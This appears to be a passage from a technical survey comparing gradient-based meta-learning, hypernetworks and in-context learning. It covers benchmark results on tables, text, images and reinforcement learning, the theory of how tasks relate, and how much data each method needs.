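| Method | Average AUC | Seconds to fit | Seconds to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.893 | 0.008 | 0.337 |
| XGBoost, tuned | 0.891 | 4.912 | 0.024 |
| MotherNet, eight networks averaged | 0.889 | 0.136 | 0.006 |
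| MotherNet, one network | 0.887 | 0.040 | 0.001 |
| Small network taught by TabPFN | 0.885 | 4.382 | 0.002 |
| MotherNet, one network, then fine-tuned | 0.883 | 0.839 | 0.002 |
| Network trained by gradient steps, tuned | 0.882 | 2.257 | 0.001 |

XGBoost builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The times exclude the hour of tuning per dataset that XGBoost, the gradient-trained network and the fine-tuned MotherNet each received. The scores vary by 0.003 or 0.004 between random splits of the data, so the top three are too close to rank. TabPFN and MotherNet differ in prediction time, with MotherNet more than 50 times as fast.

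Fine-tuning MotherNet's output on the same rows did not help. The search for good settings led either to no fine-tuning or to so much that the result was no better than an ordinary network. Müller, Curino and Ramakrishnan suspect that MotherNet has learned to avoid overfitting small datasets and that gradient steps undo this. Another reason may be that MotherNet's loss is computed on the weights it outputs, before any gradient steps, so its meta-training, unlike MAML's outer loop, does not optimize them as a starting point for fine-tuning.

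An earlier hypernetwork, HyperFast, did need fine-tuning. It scored 0.859 without fine-tuning and 0.877 with an hour of it, although 18 of the 30 test datasets were in its training data.

MotherNet did less well on TabZilla, a collection with larger datasets. MotherNet and TabPFN could use at most 3,000 rows from each dataset. TabPFN still had the best average rank of the 20 methods, at 5.1, and MotherNet came seventh, at 8.3. However, the differences among the top seven were not statistically significant.

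Howell's medical tests also showed little difference between the best methods. Given 16 labelled patients and 12 blood markers, the hypernetwork's classifiers detected liver disease with an AUC of 0.966, and TabPFN's second version scored 0.967. An in-context transformer that Howell trained scored 0.925, and logistic regression fitted to each task scored 0.930. Every method scored above 99% when using gene activity to distinguish five tumour types.

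The hypernetwork's tie with TabPFN on liver disease is less impressive because of how the test was built. Every task is a small sample from the same dataset, so the hypernetwork appears to have trained on the same markers and diagnosis it was tested on, while TabPFN had only its general training. A classifier trained on all of the dataset's training data reaches about 0.99, and a system specialised in this one problem might be expected to come close.

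Since then, the large gains have come from in-context models. The original TabPFN handled about 1,000 rows. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), released in September, handles a million and took first place on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. It led AutoGluon, a system that tunes and combines many models, by 130 Elo points in a fifth of the time. Elo is the chess rating system, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. In November, *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) reported a model that ranks first on eight benchmarks, including TabArena. TabPFN-3.5 is its closest rival on BeyondArena, a harder collection. *OrionMoE-v1.0* (2026) lists Elo ratings for TabArena classification of 1795 for the largest Kumo model and 1554 for the light version of TabPFN-3.5. Kumo Tabular and TabPFN-3.5 are both in-context learners trained on artificial tables.

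Training from scratch still wins on some kinds of table. On BeyondArena, tuned ensembles of ordinary networks beat TabPFN-3.5 on very large tables, on tables where the model must predict later events from earlier ones, and on tables where the test cases come from a new group, such as an unfamiliar hospital. Prior Labs found that TabPFN-3.5 matched the ensembles on the last two kinds when no table had more than 100,000 rows.

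The most ambitious newer hypernetwork for tables is a hybrid. Bonet, Comajoan Cara and colleagues (2025), in *iLTM*, trained it on more than 1,800 real datasets. For a new dataset, iLTM can first fit boosted trees and use them to describe each row. A hypernetwork then writes a three-layer classifier, which users can fine-tune. The final prediction mixes two sources:

scores = (1 − α) × (output of the written classifier) + α × (labels of similar rows)

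The second term weights each labelled row by its similarity to the query, much as attention does. When α is above zero, iLTM therefore keeps the support set, which MotherNet discards. iLTM beat well-tuned boosted trees and leading neural networks for tabular data, but its success cannot be credited to the hypernetwork alone, because the system also uses trees, retrieval and optional gradient steps.

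MotherNet's speed advantage has also narrowed. It was compared with a version of TabPFN that reprocessed all the labelled rows for each batch of queries. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the version before 3.5, stores the rows' keys and values in a compact cache, after which each query takes 0.1 to 3 milliseconds in batches of 100. It can also train a small network or a set of trees to imitate its predictions on one dataset and run on an ordinary processor. MotherNet's networks are still faster than the cached model, but the imitations have similar speed to MotherNet's networks, though they take extra time to train.

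### When the hypernetwork has more weights to write

Mittal and colleagues trained hypernetworks and in-context transformers on the same tasks, from linear regression to image classification. In the image tasks, they reassigned the labels at random, so a model had to learn each task from its support set. They also scrambled the pixels in the images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (FashionMNIST). For ImageNet, they first used a pretrained vision model to turn the photographs into features.

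The transformer here processes one batch of up to 100 examples per pass, for either one pass or ten, and improves its answer with each pass. The first row of the table gives squared error, and the other rows give the percentage of images misclassified.

| Task | Hypernetwork, 1 pass | In-context, 1 pass | Hypernetwork, 10 passes | In-context, 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 16.3 | 14.8 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
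| MNIST | 43.9 | 24.9 | 36.6 | 9.7 |
| FashionMNIST | 35.9 | 22.8 | 29.8 | 17.8 |
| ImageNet | 90.8 | 43.0 | 93.2 | 12.3 |
| CIFAR-10, after training on ImageNet | 60.9 | 19.4 | 28.8 | 15.9 |

The hypernetwork's only clear win is on linear regression with ten passes, where the test's design favors it. Between passes, it keeps all 100 coefficients, while the in-context model keeps only its current prediction for the query, a single number that cannot hold much of what earlier batches showed about the function.

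On images, the in-context model beats the hypernetwork that receives examples on every task. One handicap is that the hypernetwork could write only a linear classifier, which draws straight boundaries between classes, while the in-context model had no such limit. This probably matters for the scrambled digits and clothing, but it explains the photograph results poorly. The version that received gradients instead of examples also wrote a linear classifier, and it did slightly better than the in-context model on CIFAR-10. So a good linear classifier exists for those features, and the hypernetwork did not produce it from the examples.

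The number of weights seems to be the larger problem. A linear classifier needs one weight for every combination of feature and class, and the ImageNet tasks have up to 100 classes. Even the version with gradients misclassified 83.4% of those images. MotherNet, which generates a more flexible classifier and nearly matches TabPFN, had much easier tasks in this respect, with at most 100 features and ten classes.

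### Text

Howell trained a small byte-level transformer on Wikipedia text. A hypernetwork then read 512 bytes and generated a rank-4 LoRA adapter. Using this adapter, the model had to predict the text that followed without seeing those 512 bytes. Lower scores are better.

| Method | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| No context | 1.814 |
| 512 bytes in the prompt | 1.645 |
| Adapter from the hypernetwork | 1.789 |
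| Adapter trained on the 512 bytes | 2.557 |

The simplest way to compare such results is the share of the in-context gain that an adapter recovers:

share = (score with adapter − score with nothing) / (score with prompt − score with nothing)

The share here is 0.025 / 0.169, or about 15%. Over three repeated runs, Howell reports 14.0% for a model with 5 million parameters and 11.2% for one with 15 million. The average losses printed for the same runs give 19% and 17%, so the exact figures are uncertain. Either way, the share is small and was no larger for the bigger model.

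The share recovered rose with the adapter's size, from 5% at rank 1 to 13% at rank 4, 18% at rank 16 and 21% at rank 64. The last step added only three points, though it quadrupled the adapter to 688,000 parameters, about an eighth as many as the model itself. More capacity alone would apparently not close the gap.

Ordinary gradient steps did worst, because an adapter trained from scratch on 512 bytes overfits them. The test did not include gradient-based meta-learning, so this result is not evidence against it. In Tandon and colleagues' test-time training, which also takes gradient steps on text, starting from a meta-learned initialization made a large difference.

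A result for Doc-to-LoRA, the hypernetwork that turns documents into adapters, appears to contradict the low figure. In one SQuAD evaluation, the model scored 0.185 without the passage, 0.886 with the passage in its prompt and 0.740 with the adapter. By the same formula, the adapter recovered 0.555 / 0.701, or 79%, of the gain from putting the passage in the prompt. Zhong and colleagues' averages for Qwen3-4B on six question-answering tests differ again.

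| System | Model | What the score measures | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howell's hypernetwork | 5 million parameters | Prediction of the next bytes | 14% |
| Doc-to-LoRA | Gemma 2 2B | Share of the reference answer's words found | 79% |
| Doc-to-LoRA, retrained | Qwen3-4B | F1 | below zero |
| SHINE | Qwen3-4B | F1 | 13% |
| CLIK | Qwen3-4B | F1 | 39% |

The two Doc-to-LoRA rows show how much depends on the measure, since F1 penalises its overlong answers and the first evaluation does not.

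Predicting the next bytes is hard for an adapter in a different way, because the 512 bytes may stop in the middle of a word. A model with that text in its prompt can finish the word, continue the sentence and repeat a name from the line before. An adapter would have to store the last few letters exactly to do the same. By contrast, a question about a document is complete in itself and the answer is often a short phrase, so the adapter only has to supply the missing fact.

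The two systems also differ in size and training. Gemma 2 2B is about 400 times as large as Howell's 5-million-parameter model and can already answer questions. Doc-to-LoRA trained for days on questions about documents, while Howell's hypernetwork trained for 4,000 steps to predict the next bytes. These differences all favour Doc-to-LoRA, and no experiment has varied them one at a time. A good first experiment would be to measure how well Doc-to-LoRA's adapters predict the text that follows a document.

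The prompt beats the adapter in every row. A hypernetwork can extract more from text than the 14% result suggests, but the 79% result is atypical.

### Adding an adapter to a prompt

A developer could also combine in-context learning with a hypernetwork. *Meta-Tool* (Kumar, 2026) tested this combination with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on four tool-use benchmarks: calling programming interfaces, querying databases, navigating websites and typing system commands. The prompt contained the tool's documentation and five examples. A hypernetwork with 227.8 million parameters took the same material as input and generated LoRA adapters for the model's first seven layers.

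| In the prompt | Adapter | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Neither examples nor documentation | no | 3.5% |
| Documentation | no | 25.5% |
| Five examples | no | 42.0% |
| Five examples and documentation | no | 47.0% |
| Five examples and documentation | yes | 47.0% |

The adapter did not change the success rate on any of the four benchmarks. This is odd, because an adapter that changed the model's behaviour would normally make it succeed on a few more tasks and fail on a few others, and with 50 tasks per benchmark, each one moves the score by two points. This adapter probably had hardly any effect on the answers, even though some of its matrices were large.

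The result also doesn't establish whether hypernetworks work for tools in general. Everything the hypernetwork read was already in the prompt, so the adapter could add no new information. An adapter is usually meant to replace the examples, and testing that would require a run with the adapter and an otherwise empty prompt, which the table doesn't include. Even a mediocre adapter could have been useful compared with the 3.5% baseline.

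Prompting was sensitive to badly formatted examples. When Kumar replaced two of the five examples with badly formatted ones, average success fell from 47.0% to 37.0%, and from 38% to 14% on the benchmark with the strictest format.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives rewards instead of correct answers. The support set is the agent's own experience, so it depends on what the agent has tried. MAML takes gradient steps on the rewards from a few trial runs. An in-context agent is a recurrent network or transformer that reads its past actions and rewards while its weights stay fixed. A hypernetwork can turn the same history into weights for the policy, the network that chooses actions.

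MAML has done poorly here. Rakelly and colleagues (2019) compared MAML-style methods and a recurrent agent with PEARL, which infers a short code for the task and gives it to the policy as an extra input. On simulated robots, PEARL needed 20 to 100 times less experience in meta-training than the others. Much of the saving came from reusing old experience, which the other methods could not do, so the result reflects PEARL's training algorithm as well as its way of adapting.

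Hypernetworks depend heavily on their starting weights. In *Hypernetworks in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Beck and colleagues found that hypernetworks learned badly from a naive random start, but improved results on several simulated robot benchmarks when initialised better. A year later, in *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL*, Beck and colleagues combined a hypernetwork with a recurrent network. The recurrent network read the experience in context, and the hypernetwork converted the resulting memory into the policy's weights. Recurrent networks did well on their own, but the combination beat every other method in the study, including more complicated ones designed for the purpose.

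Howell's more recent test is less favourable to weight generation. A simulated runner has to reach a target speed, and scores closer to zero are better. One policy received the inferred task code as an extra input, as in PEARL, and the other used it to scale and shift its own layers. At each run's best checkpoint, the first policy scored −50 and the second −57, which is a tie given the variation between the three runs. At the end of training, the scores were −48 and −70. However, scaling and shifting is a mild form of weight generation, whereas Beck and colleagues' hypernetwork generated all of the policy's weights.

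In-context agents have been scaled up the most. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (2023), a transformer with a long memory, adapted to new tasks in a large family of three-dimensional games about as quickly as people did. This shows that in-context learning scales, but there was no hypernetwork or MAML agent of similar size to compare it with, so it is unknown whether those methods would scale too.

### Predicting where a hypernetwork will do well

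Howell proposes a way to forecast these outcomes. A task's resolution-K is the smallest number of support examples with which the hypernetwork achieves at least 90% of its total improvement over a single example. On sine waves, the error falls from 1.84 with one point to almost nothing with ten, so reaching 90% means an error of about 0.18 or less. The error is 0.31 with two points and 0.06 with three, so the resolution-K is three.

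| Task | Resolution-K | Hypernetwork's result |
|---|---|---|
| Gene activity | 1 | Tie, with every method near perfect |
| Blood tests | 2 | Tie with TabPFN |
| Sine waves | 3 | Beats MAML |
| Shapes | 12 | As accurate as the noise allows, and fastest |
| Continuing text | not reached within 512 bytes | Loses to the prompt |
| Grid puzzles with new rules | not reached | Solves none |

The grid puzzles come from ARC, in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to find the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. The hypernetwork trained on computer-generated variants of known puzzles. It solved 11.5% of new examples of rules it had trained on, 3.6% of the original puzzles on which the variants were based, and 0% of puzzles with unfamiliar rules. The experiment tested no other method, so it is unclear whether an in-context model of this size would have solved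 any.

The idea behind resolution-K is plausible. If a few examples fully determine a task, a small set of weights can represent it, however many inputs the task has. The gene data has 1,000 inputs but needs only one example per class.

Resolution-K, however, is a weaker predictor than the table suggests. Measuring it requires a trained hypernetwork, and if that hypernetwork has failed to learn the task, its error may never clearly level off. "Not reached" could therefore mean either that the task is difficult or that the hypernetwork is poor. There are also only six tasks, so many other properties could sort them equally well. Resolution-K could still save money as a pilot test if its value for a small hypernetwork turned out to match that for a large one.

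## What does each method assume about how tasks are related?

A few examples alone can't determine the weights of a whole network. Yao and colleagues point out that estimating separate parameters for each case is ill-posed unless the designer assumes some structure, such as smooth variation between cases or a shared representation. All three methods get this structure from the training tasks, but they rely on different features of those tasks.

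### One starting point near every solution

Gradient-based meta-learning assumes that, from some shared starting point θ, a few gradient steps lead close to the best weights for each task. The simplest case is when the best weights for all the tasks lie in one small region. *Provable Guarantees for Gradient-Based Meta-Learning* (Khodak, Balcan and Talwalkar, 2019) works out how much the size of that region matters.

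In their setting, a learner meets T tasks one after another. Each task has m examples, and the learner updates its weights after each one. Its regret on a task is its total loss minus the total loss of φ*, the best fixed weights for that task. If the losses are convex (bowl-shaped) and their slopes never exceed G, gradient descent from θ with step size η guarantees

regret ≤ ‖φ* − θ‖² / 2η + ηG²m

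Small steps raise the first part of the bound because the learner moves slowly from θ to φ*, while large steps raise the other part because single examples change the parameters too much. The best step size balances the two and gives √2 · G · ‖φ* − θ‖ · √m, so the bound on regret is proportional to the distance between the start and the solution.

If the learner moves its start to the average of the solutions it has found so far, its average regret per task is at most of the order of

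(D* + D log T / (D*T)) √m

D is the width of the whole space of allowed weights, and D* is the largest distance between the solutions of any two tasks. The log T term is there because the learner doesn't know in advance where the solutions are, and it shrinks towards zero as tasks accumulate. A learner that starts afresh on every task has a bound of order D√m, so if D* is a tenth of D, meta-learning with many tasks cuts the bound to about a tenth. Dividing by m shows that halving D* lowers the bound per example as much as quadrupling the number of examples.

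Khodak and colleagues also prove that no learner can do much better by assuming only that the tasks' solutions are close together, because an adversary can always choose tasks that force an average regret of at least GD*√m/4. If the solutions are scattered across the whole space, their method does only a constant factor worse than learning each task from scratch.

One test of the assumption that related tasks have solutions close together used 812 tasks of matching sentences to one of four Wikipedia articles. The model was logistic regression, which has a convex loss. Its weights were confined to a ball of radius 1, and the solutions of the 32-shot tasks fitted into a region of radius 0.32.

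The theorem covers methods like Reptile on convex losses, not full MAML or deep networks. In a deep network, the distance between solutions also depends on the features. Once an image network has good features, a new task may need only a new head, so meta-training can bring the solutions closer together as well as find their centre. It can't bring them closer for linear functions of 100 inputs, on which MAML did badly. If the coefficients of these functions are independent standard normal numbers, each solution lies about 10 from the mean and about 14 from any other solution.

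### The starting point as a prior

Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, expressed the same assumption in terms of probability. Each task's weights φ come from a prior distribution centred on θ, and meta-training looks for the θ that makes the data from all the training tasks most likely. The exact calculation averages over every possible φ:

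p(all data | θ) = product over tasks of ∫ p(task's data | φ) p(φ | θ) dφ

MAML replaces each integral with a single φ, the one that its inner gradient steps reach.

MAML does not set the prior's width explicitly, but the number of gradient steps implies one. For linear regression with squared error, Grant and colleagues show that a fixed number of steps from θ gives exactly the most probable weights under a normal prior with mean θ. In the one-weight example, the weight starts at 1, the support points lie on a line of slope 2, and each step halves the remaining distance, so taking fewer steps leaves the weight closer to 1, as a narrower prior would.

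| Gradient steps | Adapted slope | Prior variance that gives the same slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 1.4 |

The true variance of the slopes is 1, so the ideal slope is 11/6, which lies between the slopes reached after two and three gradient steps. Taking more steps is equivalent to assuming less strongly that the new task resembles the old ones.

Unlike a real prior, the implied variance depends on where the support inputs lie. If both points were at x = 1, two steps would imply a variance of 0.28 instead of 0.6. The correspondence is even looser for neural networks, because gradient descent may not reach the most probable weights.

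The Bayesian reading shows that MAML suits tasks whose solutions form a single cluster. Suppose half the slopes are near −10 and half are near 10. The best starting slope is then near 0, about 10 away from every solution. Yao and colleagues call an average case like this, which matches no real task, a phantom population. A hypernetwork could handle these tasks easily, since one clear example is enough to tell the two groups apart.

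### A regular map from descriptions to weights

A hypernetwork lets solutions lie far apart, but it assumes that some function f turns each task description I into good weights, and that a network can learn f from the training tasks. Galanti and Wolf (2020), in *On the Modularity of Hypernetworks*, compare this design with an ordinary network that receives the encoded description as an extra input:

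hypernetwork: g(x; f(I))

task as an input: q(x, e(I))

Galanti and Wolf calculate how many weights g and q, the networks that answer queries, each need to keep the error below ε for every target function of a given smoothness. Their proof for hypernetworks requires good weights to change continuously with the description, so that similar descriptions can have similar weights.

In the table, a query x has m₁ numbers, a description I has m₂ numbers, and the target functions have bounded first derivatives. The last column ignores constant factors.

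| Network | Order of the number of weights | With m₁ = 2, m₂ = 3 and ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| g in a hypernetwork | ε^(−m₁) | 100 |
| q, with a code e(I) of fixed length | at least ε^(−(m₁+m₂)) | 100,000 |
| q, with a code of any length | at least ε^(−min(m₁+m₂, 2m₁)) | 10,000 |

The network g needs no more weights than a network built for a single task. Galanti and Wolf call this property modularity. The network q needs more weights because the same ones have to serve every task. Adding a code to q's input only shifts the biases in its first layer, while a hypernetwork can change every weight in g.

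This theorem doesn't limit the size of f, so a larger f could offset the saving in g. To bound the total, Galanti and Wolf also assume that the task weights are linear combinations of a small number of smooth features of the description, which means, roughly, that tasks differ in only a few ways. The whole hypernetwork then needs on the order of ε^(−m₁) + ε^(−m₂) trainable parameters, or 1,100 in the example, while the alternative still needs at least 100,000.

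In one experiment, networks received a picture and a rotated copy and had to identify the angle of rotation. A hypernetwork, in which one network generates the weights of another, made far fewer errors than a design in which one network passes an embedding to another as input. This was true for both handwritten digits and small photographs, even though the main network in the embedding design had about ten times as many weights as the one in the hypernetwork. Adding layers to the weight-generating network reduced the errors further, but adding layers to the embedding network did not help.

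The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. They also don't show that hypernetworks outperform in-context learners, because the lower bounds apply to ordinary layered networks, not to attention, which multiplies the query's vectors by vectors from the support set. The theorems describe the hardest functions of a given smoothness, so easier tasks, such as Howell's simulated-runner task, may not need generated weights.

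### New combinations of known parts

Continuity helps with tasks that resemble the training tasks. A hypernetwork may also be able to generalize to less similar tasks if tasks are built from shared parts. For example, an agent that has learned to push green boxes and jump over red ones should be able to push red boxes and jump over green ones.

Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions that Generalize Compositionally*, studied when this works. Their tasks come from a "teacher" network whose weights are a sum of modules:

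task weights = z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + … + z_MΘ_M

Each Θ is a fixed set of weights, and most of the strengths z are zero in any one task. A "student" hypernetwork sees only inputs and outputs, and has to discover the modules for itself. Schug and colleagues prove that a student that fits its training tasks perfectly will also solve every other combination, given unlimited data per task and three main conditions:

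- Every module appears in at least one training task.
- The training tasks connect all the modules, directly or through other modules.
- The student has the same number of modules and hidden units as the teacher.

Their example with six modules shows why connections between modules matter. Suppose the training tasks combine modules 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 5 and 6. The student has trained on all six modules but will probably fail on a task that combines 1 and 6. Reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change its output, so the student may have learned modules 1 to 3 with the units in one order and modules 4 to 6 with them in another. Adding modules 1 and 6 then combines unrelated units. Training on modules 3 and 4 together makes the student use the same order for all six. With that pair included, five of the fifteen possible pairs are enough, with three tasks of different strengths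 for each pair.

In experiments with limited data, hypernetworks reached high accuracy on unseen combinations of modules, while MAML and its last-layer version, ANIL, failed. But hypernetworks did worse than MAML and ANIL when training left out a module entirely. They also did badly when each training task used only one module, because nothing then connected the modules.

Results were similar in a more realistic test, where an agent in a grid world had to reach a given object in a given quadrant of a maze and perform a given action. Hypernetworks predicted the best behaviour for new combinations of goals more accurately than MAML and ANIL. The hypernetworks' accuracy also fell more when training left out one quadrant, which suggests that they had been relying on the parts that tasks share.

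In these experiments, Schug and colleagues use gradient descent to find the code that the hypernetwork receives for each task, much as CAVIA adjusts a short context vector. Their hypernetworks beat MAML because the search covers only mixtures of modules instead of all possible weights. The experiments therefore don't test whether a hypernetwork can produce good weights in one pass. A one-pass system such as Doc-to-LoRA would also need an encoder that can identify an unfamiliar combination of modules from its description, and the theorem doesn't cover that step.

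The requirement that student and teacher match in size is also hard to meet, since nobody knows how many modules a real family of tasks has. In practice, a slightly larger student learned better. But when modules were either on or off, the student recovered them less well once it had more than eight times as many hidden units or twice as many modules as the teacher. Accuracy also fell when a task combined more modules than any training task.

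Later work supports the importance of modular structure but leaves open how a network must acquire it. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that networks with a separate channel for each input generalised far outside their training data on functions built from one-variable parts. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) gives conditions under which training can recover reusable skills for language-model reasoning and the mechanisms that route information between them. However, the title of Redhardt, Akram and Schug's *Scaling Can Lead to Compositional Generalization* (2025) suggests that built-in modules may not be essential.

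### Enough different tasks in training

In-context learning assumes that training has covered the new task or its parts. In theory, a model that minimises its training loss outputs the posterior predictive of its training distribution, which gives no weight to tasks outside that distribution.

Suppose a model has trained only on lines with slopes 0 and 1, with noise of variance 1, and its prompt contains the points (1, 2) and (2, 4). Slope 1 fits these points badly, but slope 0 fits them much worse. The ideal model for this training distribution gives slope 1 about 1,800 times the probability of slope 0, and predicts almost exactly 3 at x = 3. The ideal model for the full family of slopes predicts 5.5.

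Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested whether real transformers are this limited. They drew a fixed set of linear functions of eight inputs and trained a transformer on fresh noisy examples of those functions, with up to 16 examples per prompt. They then compared its predictions with two rules. The recall rule averages the coefficient vectors wᵢ of the training tasks according to how well they fit the prompt:

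w = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

Eᵢ is the total squared error of task i on the examples, and σ² is the noise variance. Ridge regression ignores the list of training tasks and is the best rule for the whole normal distribution from which the tasks came:

w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like a rule that recalls the training tasks, doing as well as possible on those tasks and poorly on new ones. As the number of training tasks grew, its predictions became closer to those of ridge regression.

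The decisive test was to train the transformer for longer on the same tasks. When the number of training tasks was below a threshold, which lay somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, extra training made the transformer behave more like the recall rule. Above the threshold, extra training made it behave more like ridge regression, and it solved new tasks almost as well as possible.

This is surprising because the recall rule always has the lowest possible training loss. Above the threshold, the transformer generalises by failing to reach that minimum. To test whether the transformer stores the training tasks imprecisely, Raventós and colleagues compared it with a recall rule blurred by the optimal amount. The transformer still did better at intermediate numbers of tasks.

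The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of inputs doubled, from about 2¹⁴ tasks with 8 inputs to 2¹⁶ with 32. It grew more slowly than the number of tasks needed to cover the space, which grows exponentially. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making that transformer deeper or wider raised it. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered the threshold but made predictions less accurate.

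The "new" tasks in this experiment came from the same normal distribution as the training tasks. The result therefore shows that a transformer can generalise from a sample of tasks to the distribution they came from, but not that it can generalise beyond that distribution. The threshold is also hard to apply to language models, because nobody knows how to count the tasks in a collection of text.

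### Outside the training family

A model trained on several families of functions also has to identify which family a prompt belongs to. *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023) describes this ability as narrow. This is to be expected because, as the linear example above shows, a model can choose the best of the explanations it learned in training even when all of them are wrong. The cases where TabPFN did worse than a Gaussian process in the tests by Johnson and colleagues fit this pattern.

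New combinations of familiar parts are a partial exception. *Attention as a Hypernetwork* (Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) showed, using reasoning puzzles, that transformers can sometimes solve them, so a task can count as "in training" even if that exact task never appeared there.

Deployment can also break the assumption, shared by all three methods, that the support set and the queries come from the same task. *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where people change their data to get a better decision, such as loan applicants who adjust their reported income. As the share of manipulated inputs rose, TabPFN became less accurate and produced more false positives. The proposed remedy is to simulate the manipulation and add the resulting examples to the model's context, without changing any weights.

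### What happens when an assumption fails?

With gradient-based meta-learning, a bad start mostly means that adaptation takes more time and data. In the one-weight example, if the right slope were 101 instead of 2, ten steps from the start at 1 would reduce the distance from 100 to about 0.1. Extra steps also weaken the start's protection against overfitting, so they help only if the support set is large enough. The step size must suit the new task too, as MAML's divergence on Howell's taller waves showed.

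A hypernetwork outputs weights in the usual format whether or not they suit the task. *Context Channel Capacity* (Cheng, 2026) tested what happens when a hypernetwork trained on five tasks, each involving two of the ten handwritten digits, receives the signal for the wrong task. With the right signal, it classified 98.8% of images correctly. With the wrong one, accuracy fell by 97.6 percentage points to about 1.2%, below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten digits. The network was probably still working normally, but choosing between the digits of another task.

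An in-context learner can be just as wrong and still be confident. On points from the line y = 2x, a model limited to slopes 0 and 1 becomes more certain of slope 1 with each additional point, because slope 0 fits each point even worse.

If the support set contains correct answers, an operator can detect many of these failures by holding back some examples and testing the adapted model on them. This takes more than a couple of examples. On the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), a slope of 1 gives errors of 1 and 2. Noise with variance 1 could explain those two errors, but not similar errors on twenty points. If the support set is only a written description or a document, it has no answers to test against, so a failure may go unnoticed until someone checks the model's output.

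After an operator finds a failure, MAML can take more gradient steps with the same procedure. A purely one-pass method can only run again on a different description or different examples. A developer can add gradient steps to a hypernetwork, but they may not help. In Schug and colleagues' experiments, extra steps only partly restored accuracy on tasks that combined more modules than the training tasks did. On ordinary tabular datasets, fine-tuning improved HyperFast's classifiers but not MotherNet's.

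## How much data does each method need?

"Data" here can mean either the number of tasks that meta-training needs, which the developer has to find once, or the number of examples that a user has to supply for each new task. A method can need few of one and many of the other. Text-to-LoRA, for instance, needs hundreds of training tasks but no examples from a new task.

| System | Tasks in meta-training | Material for one new task |
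|---|---|---|
| MAML on sine waves, in Howell's test | 1.75 million | 10 points |
| Howell's hypernetwork on sine waves | 7.7 million | 10 points |
| Garg and colleagues' transformer, on linear functions of 20 inputs | 32 million | 20 to 40 examples |
| iLTM, for tables | More than 1,800 | The labelled rows of one table |
| Text-to-LoRA | 479 | A short description |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 3.2 million or more | One document |
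| GPT-3 | Unknown | Typically 10 to 100 examples |

For Doc-to-LoRA, a conference poster by Charakorn and colleagues gives a larger count of 20 million texts, each with five question-answer pairs.

The tasks in these counts differ greatly in how much work they take to create. A short program can generate unlimited sine waves, and almost any document can become a task for Doc-to-LoRA. But each of Text-to-LoRA's 479 tasks is a separate dataset with its own instructions. Text-to-LoRA's scores on unseen tasks rose with the number of training tasks, so a larger collection might have helped.

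Developers can make many tasks from a small dataset by recombining its classes. The training part of MiniImageNet has only 64 classes, but choosing five at a time gives about 7.6 million different tasks. These tasks reuse the same photographs, so they are much less useful for training than 7.6 million unrelated tasks would be. Researchers mostly don't know how many tasks are enough outside toy problems, such as the linear functions for which Raventós and colleagues measured a threshold.

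### Why a learned prior helps most when examples are few

The one-weight example shows how the two quantities interact. The slopes of the tasks have variance 1, and so does the noise. Let μ be the average slope that a system has learned from its training tasks. The best estimate for a new task is then

w = (μ + Σxy) / (1 + Σx²)

This is a weighted average of μ and ŵ:

w = λμ + (1 − λ)ŵ, with λ = 1 / (1 + Σx²)

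Here ŵ = Σxy / Σx² is the slope that best fits the new points alone, and λ is the weight of the prior. For the support points (1, 2) and (2, 4), the squared inputs sum to 5, so λ is 1/6. For twenty points with the same average squared input, the sum is 50, so λ is 1/51.

| Support set | Weight of the prior | Average squared error, no prior | Average squared error, correct prior | Shift from a prior mean that is wrong by 10 |
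|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point at x = 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Two points, at x = 1 and x = 2 | 1/6 | 0.2 | 0.167 | 1.67 |
| Twenty points | 1/51 | 0.02 | 0.0196 | 0.20 |

With one data point, a correct prior halves the average squared error in the slope. It cuts the error by a sixth with two points and by only 2% with twenty.

More examples also limit the damage from a bad prior. If μ is wrong by 10, the estimate is off by 10/6, or 1.67, with two points, and by 10/51, or about 0.20, with twenty. For a query at x = 3, the prediction is then off by 5 with two points and by about 0.6 with twenty. Even with twenty points, the 0.20 error in the estimate exceeds the typical error from noise alone, which is 0.14, so a user with a prior this bad would still do better to ignore it.

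Pretraining gives a language model a prior too, though nobody can write it down as a single number. Prompting relies heavily on this prior, while fine-tuning can move the weights far from it if there is enough data. Prompting should therefore do better with few examples and fine-tuning with many. Most experiments show this pattern, but the number of examples at which fine-tuning overtakes prompting ranges from a few dozen to many thousands.

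### Prompting and fine-tuning as examples increase

An influential early result seemed to favour fine-tuning even with few examples. In *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) introduced IA3, the adapter that learns only multipliers, and used it to fine-tune the 11-billion-parameter model T0 on 20 to 70 examples per task. The fine-tuned T0 had a median accuracy of 72.4% across nine datasets. GPT-3, which is 16 times as large, reached 66.6% with examples in its prompt.

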